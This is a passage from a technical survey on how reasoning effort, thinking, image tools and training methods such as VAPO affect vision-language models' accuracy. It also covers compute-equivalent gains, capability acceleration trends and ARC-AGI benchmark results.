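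| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 86.8 → 85.8 | 95.8 → 97.5 | 81.8 → 77.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 63.1 → 80.5 | 55.1 → 97.5 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 125 → 2,951 | 65.5 → 73.7 | 77.7 → 83.3 | 58.3 → 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 70.2 → 68.9 | 85.5 → 93.3 | 62.1 → 47.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 35.3 → 67.6 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 35.9 → 55.7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 752 → 13,351 | 10.9 → 41.6 | 21.1 → 70.3 | 5.4 → 26.1 |

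Lowering the reasoning effort reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42.4 points on mathematics and symbols but only 3.1 on vision. A ceiling effect can't explain the small change on vision, because the model scored about 30 points below the maximum even at high effort.

Across all 18 models, higher effort added an average of 23 points on mathematics and symbols, 15 on spatial tasks and 4 on vision. The smallest gains were on counting objects (1.9 points) and following arrows or pointers (2.0). Eight models scored lower on vision at high effort than at low effort. Most of those drops were small, and each model's change is quite uncertain because there were only 51 vision families.

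More effort mainly made the models more consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4, the share of questions it solved at least once in four attempts, was 97.9% at both settings. Its pass^4 on single questions, the share it solved on all four attempts, rose from 90.7% to 97.5%. At high effort, almost no questions had a mix of right and wrong answers, and the remaining failures were on about 11 questions that it nearly always got wrong.

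The amount of thinking at the low setting varied widely between models. Among the 12 highest-ranked models, the five that averaged fewer than 35 thinking tokens at low effort scored 17 to 32 points lower there than at their highest setting. The other seven averaged at least 65 tokens and scored at most 14 points lower. Gemini 4 Neon used 787 tokens at its low setting, which may have been enough for questions this easy.

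The Gemini 3.6 Flash results come closer to a true comparison of thinking on and off, because the model used no thinking tokens at its minimal setting. Its vision score about doubled, from 14.9% without thinking to 30.5% at low effort, but did not improve further at high effort (29.2%). Its score on mathematics and symbols rose from 2.2% without thinking to 56.5% at low effort and 69.6% at high effort. The newer Gemini 4 Argon also reported no thinking tokens at its low setting, but its vision scores at low and high effort differed by no more than 0.2 points.

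#### What the remaining errors were

At the highest effort, 73% of the wrong answers were perception errors. The most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the cases where a model failed a question, its answer was off by one or had just one wrong element.

Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, sorted the errors by cause. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the work, chose the same cause 84% of the time, and classed 72% of the errors as perception errors. The share of perception errors is therefore fairly reliable for these wrong answers, but two features of the test affect how to interpret it. The models were already using their highest effort, which had removed many of the errors on text, and the two weakest models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave a third of all the wrong answers.

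The models' order of difficulty was almost the reverse of people's. On the original questions, the models averaged 98% on mathematics and symbols and 83% on vision. People, who answered a larger set of candidate questions, did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and symbols (76%).

#### How the selection of questions affects the results

The researchers kept a candidate question only if at least one model from an earlier group failed it at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Models would score much higher on a random sample of easy questions.

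The selection guaranteed that some older model had trouble with every question, whether text or image. This affects the comparison of text with images more than the comparison of current models with each other, because 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. Newer models have since overcome more of the trouble with text than with images.

The remaining difference varies by model. GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 was 8.0 points lower on the image families than on the text families, while Claude Fable 5.1's was 46.4 points lower. The two sets contain different questions, so these differences can't be attributed strictly to the use of images. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra's result shows that a reasoning model can be nearly as reliable on easy image questions as on easy text questions. GPT-6.2 Astra already scored 83.7% on vision with an average of 14 thinking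 tokens, so most of that reliability did not come from long reasoning.

### How model size changes the gain

The gain from thinking grows with model size on some tests and shrinks with it on others. The table shows how many more points the Thinking version of Qwen3-VL scored than the Instruct version.

| Test | 2B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | +12.3 | +4.2 | +2.1 | +0.9 |
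| MMMU | +8.0 | +4.5 | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| MathVision | +14.3 | +8.8 | +6.8 | +8.1 |
| OCRBench | −6.6 | −7.7 | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| WildTableBench | −1.7 | +4.8 | +3.7 | +9.5 |

On MathVista and MMMU, the smallest model gained most from thinking. It had more errors to remove, but on MathVista thinking also removed a larger share of them, 32% at 2 billion parameters compared with 6% at 235 billion. The larger Instruct models may already solve most of these problems with a short explanation, and some of their remaining errors may come from misreadings or faulty questions. On MathVision, which has harder problems, thinking removed between a fifth and a quarter of the errors at both sizes.

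On WildTableBench, turning thinking on helped the largest model most and lowered the smallest model's score by 1.7 points. That loss is about 16 of 928 questions, so it is weak evidence that thinking does harm. A model that gets only 6% of these questions right probably can't read the tables well enough for more reasoning to help.

Among the commercial models in Humanity's First Exam, those that gained the most on vision had done badly at low effort. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Fable 5.1 each gained more than 10 points, and all four had scored below 36% at low effort. No model that started above 36% gained more than 8.2 points. The developers don't publish the models' sizes, so this is only indirect evidence about size.

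Increasing a model's size can raise its scores on questions where turning on thinking makes little difference. On the cognition questions in Visual Room 2.0, Qwen3-VL's score rose from about 65% at 2 billion parameters to 75% at 32 billion, while thinking changed the score by less than 2 points at any size.

These results make sense if thinking helps most when a model can make out what it needs from the image but can't get from there to the answer in one step. This is often the case for mathematics with figures, logic problems, chart questions that require working something out, and finding a cell by counting rows. It is true of small models on the easier tests, but only of large models on dense tables. Thinking adds little when the answer is plain once the model has seen the image correctly, as in reading a word or counting a few objects, or when the model can't make out the image at all.

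## Why long reasoning can lose the image, and what helps

Thinking lowered some models' accuracy at counting cubes and reading text. One proposed cause is visual forgetting, in which a model relies less on the image as its chain of reasoning grows. The image tokens stay in the input, but under this explanation the model gives more weight to its own earlier sentences and builds on any misreading they contain.

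In *More Thought, Less Accuracy* (2025), Tian, Zou and colleagues tested this idea on three open reasoning models: R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1. All three have 7 billion parameters and are based on the standard model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

### Stopping a model partway

To find out when the model went wrong, Tian and colleagues interrupted each chain of reasoning at commas, periods and line breaks and made the model answer immediately. Stopping at 0% of the chain gives an answer without any reasoning, and stopping at 100% gives the model's normal answer. Comparing accuracy at points along the chain shows whether each further stretch of reasoning helped or hurt.

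The researchers used two tests that depend mainly on reasoning (MathVerse and LogicVista) and two that depend more on seeing (MMStar and HallusionBench). Accuracy rose early in the reasoning, then leveled off. On MMStar and HallusionBench, it fell more than 2 points from its peak, which canceled most of the earlier gain.

GPT-5 sorted Vision-R1's wrong answers by main cause. Perception errors made up 55%, logical errors 33%, and knowledge gaps most of the rest. When people checked 500 of the failures, fewer than 20 contained more than one kind of error, so assigning one cause to each failure loses little information.

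Tian and colleagues call an error recoverable if the model would have answered correctly at some earlier stopping point. They report that 32% of perception errors were recoverable, but their introduction says most were. The two claims could be consistent if the 32% is a share of all errors and perception errors make up 55% of all errors, since 32 is about 58% of 55.

Both figures overstate what stopping early could achieve. Counting a success at any stopping point gives the model many chances, as pass@k does. On a question with four options, a model that made a new random guess at each of ten stopping points would be right at least once 94% of the time. Answers at neighboring points are usually similar, so luck matters less in practice, but it still inflates the count.

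With a single stopping point, the recoverable share was much smaller, at 4.5% when stopping 20% of the way through the chain, 5.1% at 40%, 8.8% at 60% and 7.6% at 80%. These figures still leave out the right answers that stopping early would make wrong. The accuracy curves include both effects, so the drop of about 2 points is a better estimate of the harm.

### Measuring attention to the image

When a model writes a token, it divides its attention among the earlier tokens. Tian and colleagues measured the total share that went to image tokens at each step, averaged across the network's layers. In an example from MathVerse, this share fell as Vision-R1 reasoned and ended close to zero.

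Some of that fall happens because the text grows while the number of image tokens stays the same. If a model spread its attention evenly over all tokens, starting with 576 image tokens and a 50-token question, the image would get 92% of the attention at first, 66% after 250 tokens of reasoning and 5% after 10,000. The example covers about 250 tokens, so this dilution alone can't explain a fall to almost nothing, but it could explain much of the fall in a far longer chain.

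Low attention to the image can also be harmless. Once a model has correctly written down that one side of a triangle is 3 cm long, it can use that note instead of looking at the label again.

A better test is to change the model's access to the image and measure the effect on accuracy. Tian and colleagues showed the image again, at a lower resolution, at four points in the chain. In a second version, they inserted a sentence such as "I need to see the image". Attention to the image jumped immediately in both versions. Showing the image again raised accuracy by about 1.5 points over normal reasoning, and the sentence helped less. VLAA-Thinker, for example, averaged 51.7% on ten tests with normal reasoning, 52.3% with the sentence and 53.2% with the repeated image.

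These gains suggest that the models had been using the image too little. But the researchers did not insert a blank image at the same points, so some of the gain could come from the interruption itself.

The most direct evidence comes from a third test, in which the researchers paused Qwen2.5-VL-7B at different points in its reasoning and asked it whether a statement about the picture was true. Its accuracy fell toward 50%, the level expected from guessing, as the reasoning went on. However, an unrelated statement in the middle of a solution is unusual input, and it may lower accuracy even if the model can still use the image.

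All of this evidence comes from small models that wrote short reasoning chains. R1-OneVision averaged 265 tokens per answer and Vision-R1 291, whereas many current models write thousands, so the results may not apply to them. In Humanity's First Exam, higher reasoning effort slightly raised newer models' vision scores on average, though most of the remaining errors were perception errors.

### Hallucination and neglect

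Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) found in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* that thinking models ignored the image less often than instruct models did on two of three visual tests. This is the opposite of what we would expect if long reasoning made models forget the image. They studied 15 open models, seven of which accept images, and had GPT-4o label the reasoning in 15,282 responses. The labels included visual hallucination, for false statements about what the image shows, and visual neglect, for failing to use the image.

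| Test | Hallucination, instruct → thinking (%) | Neglect, instruct → thinking (%) | Accuracy, instruct → thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualPuzzles | 24.1 → 37.1 | 57.0 → 55.3 | 29.7 → 36.5 |
| MathVista | 11.2 → 14.8 | 36.6 → 20.0 | 66.6 → 77.5 |
| MMMU | 17.9 → 20.8 | 43.5 → 30.6 | 52.4 → 59.2 |

The thinking models neglected the image much less on MathVista and MMMU, and about as often on VisualPuzzles. On all three tests, they hallucinated more but were also more accurate.

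A model that perceives images as well as another can still have a higher hallucination rate if its responses contain more statements about them. If each statement has a 5% chance of being wrong, a response with five statements has a 23% chance of containing at least one mistake, and a response with nine has a 37% chance. Those figures are close to the two rates on VisualPuzzles, so the thinking models may simply have produced more statements about the images. They also recovered from hallucinations more often, reaching the right answer in 20.8% of the responses that contained one, compared with 12.1% for the instruct models.

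Responses that mentioned specific image content were right slightly less often than those that didn't. But responses whose statements about the image were accurate were right 87.8% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the others. This doesn't prove that accurate statements cause right answers, since a clear picture and an easy question would make both more likely.

GPT-4o's hallucination labels are uncertain. Nyandwi and colleagues checked its judgments against other judges only on text problems. They describe giving it the question, the correct answer and the model's response, but they don't mention the image. If it didn't see the image, GPT-4o could only infer a hallucination from the text, and knowing that an answer was wrong might make it more likely to find one. The comparison is also not fully matched, because one of the four thinking models has no instruct counterpart in the study.

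### Rewarding models for seeing correctly

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer and its format. The reward for a wrong answer doesn't depend on whether the model misread the image or reasoned badly, and a model that misreads the image still gets the full reward if its answer is right.

Tian and colleagues designed a training method called VAPO (vision-anchored policy optimization) to address this. GPT-5 first writes ten true and ten false short statements about each training image. GPT-5 doesn't see the question, so the model being trained can't judge the statements from its own solution.

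During training, the model makes five attempts at each question. The software then picks 20 points in each attempt, and at each point the model judges whether one of the statements is true, given its reasoning so far. The more statements it judges correctly, the larger its perception reward. A judgment at the end of the reasoning counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start.

VAPO therefore rewards the model for reaching the right answer in the required format and for staying able to judge what the image shows, especially late in the reasoning. The model gets the perception reward only if its final answer is right. Without that condition, it could earn the reward by writing almost no reasoning. The perception reward is at most a tenth of the reward for a right answer.

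Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 51.5% on ten tests after ordinary reinforcement learning and 55.9% after training with VAPO on the same data. VAPO added less than half an hour to a training run of almost 19 hours. The extra data can't explain much of the gain, because in a smaller experiment, using the statements as ordinary training questions added only 0.3 points, while using them for VAPO's checks added 2.0. VAPO also raised the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's average on six tests, from 64.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 68.8%.

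It is less clear that VAPO works by preventing visual forgetting. If it did, it should help most on long reasoning chains and on tests that depend heavily on seeing. Increasing the number of checks from 1 to 20 raised accuracy by 4.8 points on questions with short chains and by 4.5 points on questions with chains of more than 300 tokens. VAPO beat ordinary reinforcement learning by an average of 5.0 points on the six mathematics and logic tests, but by only 3.5 on the four general ones. Tian and colleagues say the benefit is greater on vision-heavy tests, but they base this on comparisons with other developers' models, which had different training data.

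VAPO also helped without late checks. In a smaller experiment, it gained 3.5 points with checks spread over the whole reasoning chain and 2.8 points with all of them in the first 60%. The method may make the model better at using the image throughout its reasoning.

#### Using attention as a reward

More attention to an image evidently doesn't guarantee that a model interprets it correctly. Tian and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for attention to the image instead of for correct judgments about it. This raised the average on six tests by only 0.2 points over ordinary reinforcement learning, compared with 4.4 for VAPO.

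In *ThinkWise*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had more success using attention. They measured it early in each attempt and compared it across the model's attempts at the same question. If attention was relatively strong but the answer was wrong, they rewarded longer reasoning, especially on hard problems. If the answer was right, they rewarded strong attention and discouraged unnecessary length.

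With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 58.8% on eight tests, compared with 55.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its responses were 17% shorter. Removing the bonus for attention in correct attempts lowered the average to 55.8%. Attention can therefore be useful in training, at least when the algorithm uses it to choose between attempts at the same question.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that long chains can reinforce a misreading. They point to models such as ReVisual-R1, which wrote several times as much as their own model but averaged only 46.5%. This is weak evidence because the models were trained differently, and ReVisual-R1 scored highest among the 7-billion-parameter models on MathVision's contest problems. Some of the other baseline scores look faulty. A 7-billion-parameter model called RLCS scored 3.6% on MathVerse, far below both its base model (27.1%) and its own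 3-billion-parameter version (28.0%). The grading software may have missed many of its answers.

### Reasoning that points to the image

Another remedy is to make the model show which part of the image it is using. In *Thinking with Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), the model writes coordinates next to an object's name. Asked which blue object is closest to a brown chair, for example, it gives coordinates for boxes around a blue mug and the chair, then picks "cup" from the options. A person or a program can check whether the boxes are in the right place.

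The researchers trained Gemma3-4B, a small standard model, on nearly 20,000 examples of such reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers as well as boxes that overlapped the correct regions or points that fell inside the correct objects. They also trained a version on the same reasoning without coordinates.

| Test | Original model (%) | Thinking without coordinates (%) | Thinking with boxes (%) | Thinking with points (%) |
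|---|---|---|---|---|
| TallyBench (counting) | 33.3 | 21.7 | 38.8 | 39.3 |
| CountQA (counting) | 9.9 | 4.3 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| VSR (spatial relations) | 56.7 | 51.8 | 68.1 | 64.7 |
| EmbSpatial (spatial relations) | 49.1 | 20.5 | 59.9 | 60.9 |
| SpatialMQA (spatial relations) | 25.4 | 14.2 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| MultihopSpatial (spatial relations) | 22.7 | 4.8 | 37.7 | 37.0 |

The model trained to think without coordinates did worse than the original model on every test, but its training run had gone wrong. Its responses kept getting shorter during reinforcement learning, and Zhang and colleagues blame this for its poor results. The comparison is therefore not strong evidence that ordinary thinking harms vision.

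The comparison with the original model is more informative, though it probably overstates the benefit of coordinates. Unlike the original, the new versions were also trained on thousands of counting and spatial questions, some from the training sets of the same tests. To isolate the effect of pointing, the researchers would also need a model trained to answer the same questions directly.

Rewarding accurate boxes raised scores by only 0.5 to 2.8 points, and rewarding accurate points gave no consistent gain. Most of the improvement came without these rewards. Counting remained difficult, and every version scored below 13% on CountQA.

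### Cropping, zooming and drawing

A model that only points still uses the original image tokens, whereas an image tool can supply new ones. For example, cropping the original file can restore small print that became unreadable when the software shrank the image. Because the crop arrives partway through the reasoning, it may also direct the model back to the image.

Unlike earlier models, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, could crop, enlarge and rotate an image during their reasoning. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unveils o3 and o4-mini Models*, o3 scored 86.8% on MathVista and 78.6% on CharXiv's reasoning questions. In OpenAI's launch results, o1 had scored 73.9% on MathVista, so o3 made about half as many errors on that test.

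In *Thinking with images*, OpenAI credits the new ability with large gains on every perception test it ran. But o3 was also trained differently from o1, so measuring the tools' contribution would require o3's scores without them.

OpenAI acknowledges that tools don't prevent every misreading. A model can crop the right part of an image and still misinterpret it. It may also try a different approach on each attempt at a problem, and some of those lead to wrong answers.

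Drawing was much harder for these models. *RBench-V* (Guo, Chu and colleagues, 2025) contains 803 problems that people would solve by adding lines to a figure, tracing a path through a maze or marking objects as they count them.

| | Mathematics (%) | Physics, counting and games (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 11.2 |
| o1 | 34.7 | 11.0 |
| o4-mini | 43.2 | 14.6 |
| o3 | 48.3 | 19.5 |
| People | 84.7 | 81.7 |

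o1 beat GPT-4o by 10 points in mathematics but had no lead on the other problems. Guo and colleagues noticed that models often turned geometry problems into algebra, which let them reason in text instead of drawing. This shortcut is less useful for a maze. o3 did better than o1 in both columns, but it was still far behind people.

By early 2026, Google had added image tools to Gemini 3 Flash. The model plans an approach, writes Python code to crop, label or measure the image, and views the result before continuing. Google reports that this improves accuracy by 5–10% on most vision tests (InfoQ, 2026). If that is a relative improvement, a model that scored 80% would gain 4 to 8 points. This is similar to the gain for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 7 to 10 points higher on picture puzzles with cropping and color-measuring tools than without them.

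### What a comparison with tools measures

A score with tools measures the model and its software together. If a model writes a program that counts the red squares in a grid, a right answer shows that it can program, but not that it could have counted the squares by looking. This difference may not matter to a customer, but an evaluator who wants to know whether reasoning improves vision should report separate scores for cropping alone and for code that measures the image.

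Tools can also change how much thinking appears to help. The evaluator can check this by testing all four combinations of thinking and tools:

| | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | A | B |
| Thinking on | C | D |

C − A is the gain from thinking when the model has only the original image, and D − B is the gain when it also has tools. If D − B is larger, thinking helps partly by improving how the model uses the tools. D − A combines the effects of thinking and tools, so it can't isolate the gain from thinking. The same method works for comparing two effort levels. On ConceptARC's images, more effort didn't help o3 without Python but added 11 points with it.

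The evaluator should also record how often the model used each tool, because a tool that seems useless may be one the model never used. 9to5Google reports that Gemini 3 Flash could zoom in without being told to, but still needed an explicit instruction to rotate an image or do visual mathematics.

Even a gain from cropping alone can come from the added detail, from showing the image again, or both. To separate these causes, the evaluator can show the whole image again at its original resolution, at the same point in the reasoning, and compare the scores. The token count should include the image tokens from each crop or repeated image as well as the thinking tokens.

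## What the comparisons show about progress

Even a fair comparison gives its result in percentage points on one test, and a 20-point gain on AIME can't be compared directly with a 20-point gain on a set of picture puzzles. To draw more general conclusions about progress, researchers have converted the gain from reasoning into an amount of training compute, compared how fast reasoning and standard models improved over time, and built new tests that existing models could not solve.

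### Converting the gain into training compute

Standard models score higher when developers pre-train them with more compute. In 2025, Epoch AI used this relationship to estimate how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a measure it calls the compute-equivalent gain.

Epoch's researchers took the scores and pre-training compute of several models in one family and fitted an S-shaped curve, $f$, from compute to score. They then ran the curve backward to find how much compute a standard model would need to reach the reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute of the actual standard model:

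$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = \frac{f^{-1}(\text{reasoning model's score})}{\text{standard model's pre-training compute}}$$

Suppose a standard model that used $10^{25}$ operations scores 50%, and each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a right answer on the fitted curve. With $10^{26}$ operations the odds would be 3 to 1, a score of 75%. With $10^{27}$ they would be 9 to 1, a score of 90%. A reasoning model that scores 75% therefore has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and one that scores 90% has a gain of 100.

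The estimate becomes very sensitive to small changes near the top of the scale. If the 75% were really 77%, the gain would be about 13 instead of 10. If the 90% were really 92%, it would be about 170 instead of 100.

Epoch estimated a gain of about 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond. The early reasoning models it studied had gains of very roughly 10 across that test and two sets of mathematics problems. Epoch thinks this is plausibly more than the Transformer (the network design behind nearly all current language models) contributed on the same benchmarks. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train the standard model.

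However, the measure leaves out the compute used to produce each answer. A company that serves a reasoning model avoids a large training run but pays for many more tokens on every question, so a gain of 10 doesn't mean that the same performance became ten times cheaper.

#### How much came from training and how much from longer thinking

To separate the gain from training and the gain from longer thinking, Epoch compared the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on and off. The two contributed about equally. Because their effects multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2 from each.

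To make this split, Epoch assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. It based this on Anthropic's description of 3.7 as an upgraded version of 3.5, but an upgrade could include other improvements. Even with thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so some of the gain Epoch credits to training may come from longer visible answers. Turning thinking on multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20.

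Epoch calls its estimates highly uncertain. It had few models to fit, some of their scores may reflect contamination, and the gain depends on how many tokens the evaluator allows. For the Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100.

The fitted curve probably also makes the gain look too small. Newer models in a family usually have better training methods as well as more compute, but the curve is fitted as if all of their improvement came from compute. If tenfold more compute by itself only doubled the odds in the example above, the model that scored 75% would have a gain of about 38 instead of 10.

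#### Benchmarks without a gain

Epoch also compared the average scores of reasoning models and their standard counterparts on each benchmark in its database. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 points higher on most of the others.

Reasoning models did little or no better than standard models on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and on a test of creative writing. Epoch suggests that reasoning helps less when vision limits the score or when a program can't easily check the answer. But it also found that reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, which also uses images, and on AidanBench, which asks for creative answers to open-ended questions.

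The 10% figure can't be applied to real work, because people who build benchmarks prefer questions with clear answers, and reasoning models do best on those.

### Comparing rates of progress

A compute-equivalent gain describes one pair of models. To see whether overall progress sped up, researchers need a scale that covers several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. On its scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

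Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the standard models that set a record on release, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and another to the record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The standard-model line rises by 6 points a year and the reasoning-model line by 14. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, about 6 points above the reasoning-model line and roughly at the upper edge of its 90% prediction range.

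The index also contains pairs of related models, whose scores show how large a jump reasoning produced at a given moment.

| Standard model → reasoning model | Index scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) → o1 | 129.4 → 142.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 → 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct-2507 → Thinking-2507 | 139.0 → 144.8 | 5.7 |

The Qwen models are the closest match, and the gap between them equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year. But a jump of this kind can't explain a steeper line, because adding 6 points to every reasoning model would raise the line without changing its slope. For the slope to more than double, developers must have kept finding improvements after the initial jump.

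Epoch sorted the models by a crude rule. It counted every model up to GPT-4.5 as standard, except seven named reasoning models, and every later model as reasoning, including the standard models GPT-4.1 and Instruct-2507. This doesn't affect the 14-point slope, since neither of those two models set a record, but the line for standard models stops in February 2025. Extended to July 2025, it would reach about 138, and Instruct-2507 scored 139. Standard models may therefore have kept improving at their old rate, though one model is weak evidence, and developers often train standard models on the outputs of reasoning models.

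#### Four measures of acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested whether the apparent speed-up depended on the index. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures. It judged each curve by fitting it to the earlier data only and checking how well it predicted the next six months.

Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, a combined score on mathematics tests, and the time horizon published by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For these three measures, fitting separate lines to standard and reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. The line for reasoning models began with a jump and then rose two to three times as steeply. Some smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so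 the data don't prove that progress changed abruptly when o1 appeared.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers had not trained their models for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect.

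The three measures that agree all rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and developers have worked hardest, so they do not independently confirm one another. Progress may not have sped up as much in other areas.

Even for mathematics, these trends in scores over time can't show that writing a chain of thought caused the speed-up. Around when progress sped up, developers began using much more reinforcement learning, spending much more compute on each answer, and training models to produce thinking tokens, all within a few months. Evaluators can separate the effects of some of these changes by switching thinking off in one model or comparing checkpoints.

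### The ARC-AGI tests

An index built from existing benchmarks can also rise because developers tailor their models to those benchmarks. François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to resist this. They have the same colored-grid format as ConceptARC, but each puzzle has its own rule, and official scores come from puzzles that ARC Prize keeps hidden.

ARC Prize usually gives language models the grids as digits, so the scores are evidence about finding rules, and not about seeing.

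People find the puzzles fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who took the hidden ARC-AGI-1 test scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved. People can therefore solve the puzzles, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%. If only two out of ten people solved each one, the average score would be 20%.

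#### From GPT-4o to 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2

In ARC Prize's tests on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, GPT-4o scored about 5%, o1-preview 18%, and the full o1 32% at high effort. The preview version of o3 scored 76% in December 2024, and 88% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained that version on most of the public training puzzles.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of the first ARC-AGI test but made the rules harder to find. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues reported that the released o3 scored 53% on the first test at medium effort and 3% on the second.

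By December 2025, ARC Prize had verified that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% with up to 64,000 thinking tokens, at $2.20 per puzzle. A system that repeatedly refined the answers of Gemini 3 Pro reached 54% at $30 per puzzle, about 16 points higher at about 14 times the cost. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

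Much cheaper systems improved almost as much. Entries in ARC Prize's annual contest run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, and that four teams passed 85%.

One entry used a compressed version of an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Several copies of the model each wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another agent revised their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), the developer's paper on the system, attributes the result to many choices in design, inference and training rather than to any single component. Because the score reflects the whole system, comparing it with o3's 3% doesn't show how much the underlying models improved.

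#### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, so the player must explore to discover the rules and the goal. The score also depends on how many actions the player needs. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve every game. The best models scored almost nothing at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported scores below 1% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

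GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, so OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that it did so badly at simple games. They traced much of the problem to the harness, the software around the model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), scores rose when the model kept its reasoning from one move to the next and the harness condensed long conversations so that the model could continue them.

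ARC Prize now reports results for two setups. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup, the provider adapter, uses the developer's own features for keeping hidden reasoning and condensing conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores and total costs at six effort levels.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
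|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard setup, raising effort from none to maximum added 27.5 points to the score, but raising it from none to low lowered the score by 17.7 points. With the adapter, every score was above 96%, which left almost no room for thinking to help.

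The change of setup added 61.5 points even at the lowest effort level. If the model does no hidden thinking when effort is set to "none", the setup has no hidden reasoning to preserve, so the gain must come from keeping a better record of earlier moves. In these games, limited memory seems to have held Astra back more than a lack of thinking at each move.

More effort also made the runs cheaper, at least with the adapter, where the cost fell with each increase in effort. Thinking longer before each move presumably lowered the total cost by reducing the number of moves or failed attempts. On the single-question tests, by contrast, reasoning models cost many times as much as standard ones.

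The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that Astra's 99.9% came from the software. The setup explains the difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, but not the whole score. Similar features only tripled GPT-5.6's scores, and three times 7.8% is about 23%. Astra was also far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard setup.

The ranking of the leading models depends on the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with its adapter and 49.8% without. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard setup with 81.2%, according to Faisal.

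These results don't measure how well the models interpret images. Astra's notes refer to objects by color numbers and exact coordinates, which suggests it worked from numbered cells rather than a picture.

### EnigmaEval

EnigmaEval is a better test of reasoning about mixed text and images. Its puzzles come from puzzle hunts, contests in which teams get grids, pictures and wordplay with few or no instructions, so solvers must work out what to do as well as find the answer. A response counts as correct only if the final answer matches exactly.

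According to Epoch AI, EnigmaEval has 1,184 puzzles, divided into a normal set from beginner-friendly hunts and a hard set from events such as the MIT Mystery Hunt. In the original *EnigmaEval* paper (2025), o1 solved about 7% of the normal puzzles and none of the hard ones.

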